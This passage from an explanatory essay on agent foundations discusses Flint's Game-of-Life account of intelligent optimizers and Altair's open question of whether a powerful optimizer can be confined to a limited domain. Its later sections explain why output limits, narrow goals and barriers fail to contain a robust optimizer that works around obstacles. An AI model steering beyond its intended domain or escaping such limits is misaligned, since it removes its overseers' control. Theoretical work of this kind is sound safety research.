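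If a mechanical device can clear the ash, the AI hypothesis looks doubtful. One commenter argued that the ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a single method of clearing it would work across the whole grid. Finding that method might take great intelligence, but the designer could then build it into the corner, which would need no intelligence. Flint answered that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. If simpler devices could do it, he would rather study those, because he is interested in intelligence for its power to direct the future.

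Another commenter proposed that an AI should also have to learn the rules of the grid, or find patterns in a background that isn't random. This amendment seems right. A fixed method can be enough for one kind of background, but a pattern that succeeds on many kinds has to detect which one it is in, for the same reason that the lamp's operator has to look at the other switch.

Another objection was that trees and bacteria also started small and have radically changed the Earth, without any controller that we would call intelligent. Flint replied that they differ only in degree from humans and future AIs, and that all of these differ in kind from things such as armchairs, microwave ovens and the self-driving cars of 2021, which don't start small and then rearrange large regions. He had almost named his idea the "life hypothesis". But his own condition about shapes counts against this reply,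 as a further comment implies. Trees can cover a continent with forest, but they can't arrange it into whatever simple picture somebody chooses. Like Johnston's rabbits, they are robust and influential, but they always steer towards more of themselves.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to our world. The rules of Life can erase information, so a cleaner could delete the ash. Physics at the smallest scale doesn't seem to allow information to be erased, so a real cleaner has to move the disorder somewhere else and needs energy to do it.

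### Can a powerful optimizer have a limited domain?

A commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* objected that controlling the whole grid is not what makes something an AI, because one could build a very intelligent system that doesn't aim to affect the future much. It is unclear whether such a system would stay that way. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair lists this question among the open problems, asking whether there are powerful optimizing systems whose domain is inherently limited.

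Altair compares optimization to potential energy because optimization is a kind of potential to change the future. Water in a bottle could spill, but a cap stops it, and physics explains what the cap has to withstand. Altair thinks it should likewise be possible, at least in theory, to confine a powerful optimizer's effects to an intended domain, but nobody yet has a theory that explains how.

Some obvious limits don't work by themselves. Restricting an optimizer to a few bits of output doesn't stop it from starting machinery that somebody else has built. Giving it a goal about one room doesn't keep it in the room if the goal lasts long enough. A barrier limits an optimizer less than a cap limits water, because water pushes the same way whether or not the cap has a weak point, while a robust optimizer changes its outputs when something is in the way. The robot in Flint's valley, for example,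 lifted the ball over a barrier across the slope.

Chess programs are robust in a narrower way. They beat every human player and can respond to any legal move, but they don't respond to anything off the board. If someone reaches to unplug the computer while the program is winning, it plays its next move as usual. Its domain is limited because nothing outside the game affects its choices or how its success is measured.

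A chess system can play well and be indifferent to everything outside the game, since the rules already separate the game from the rest of the world. A factory's output, however, depends on suppliers, the weather, the power grid and the people who might close it. A system that runs the factory well needs to respond to many of these, and each one gives it a possible reason to steer something outside. Altair leaves open whether a system can be powerful in a domain like this and still be indifferent to everything beyond it.
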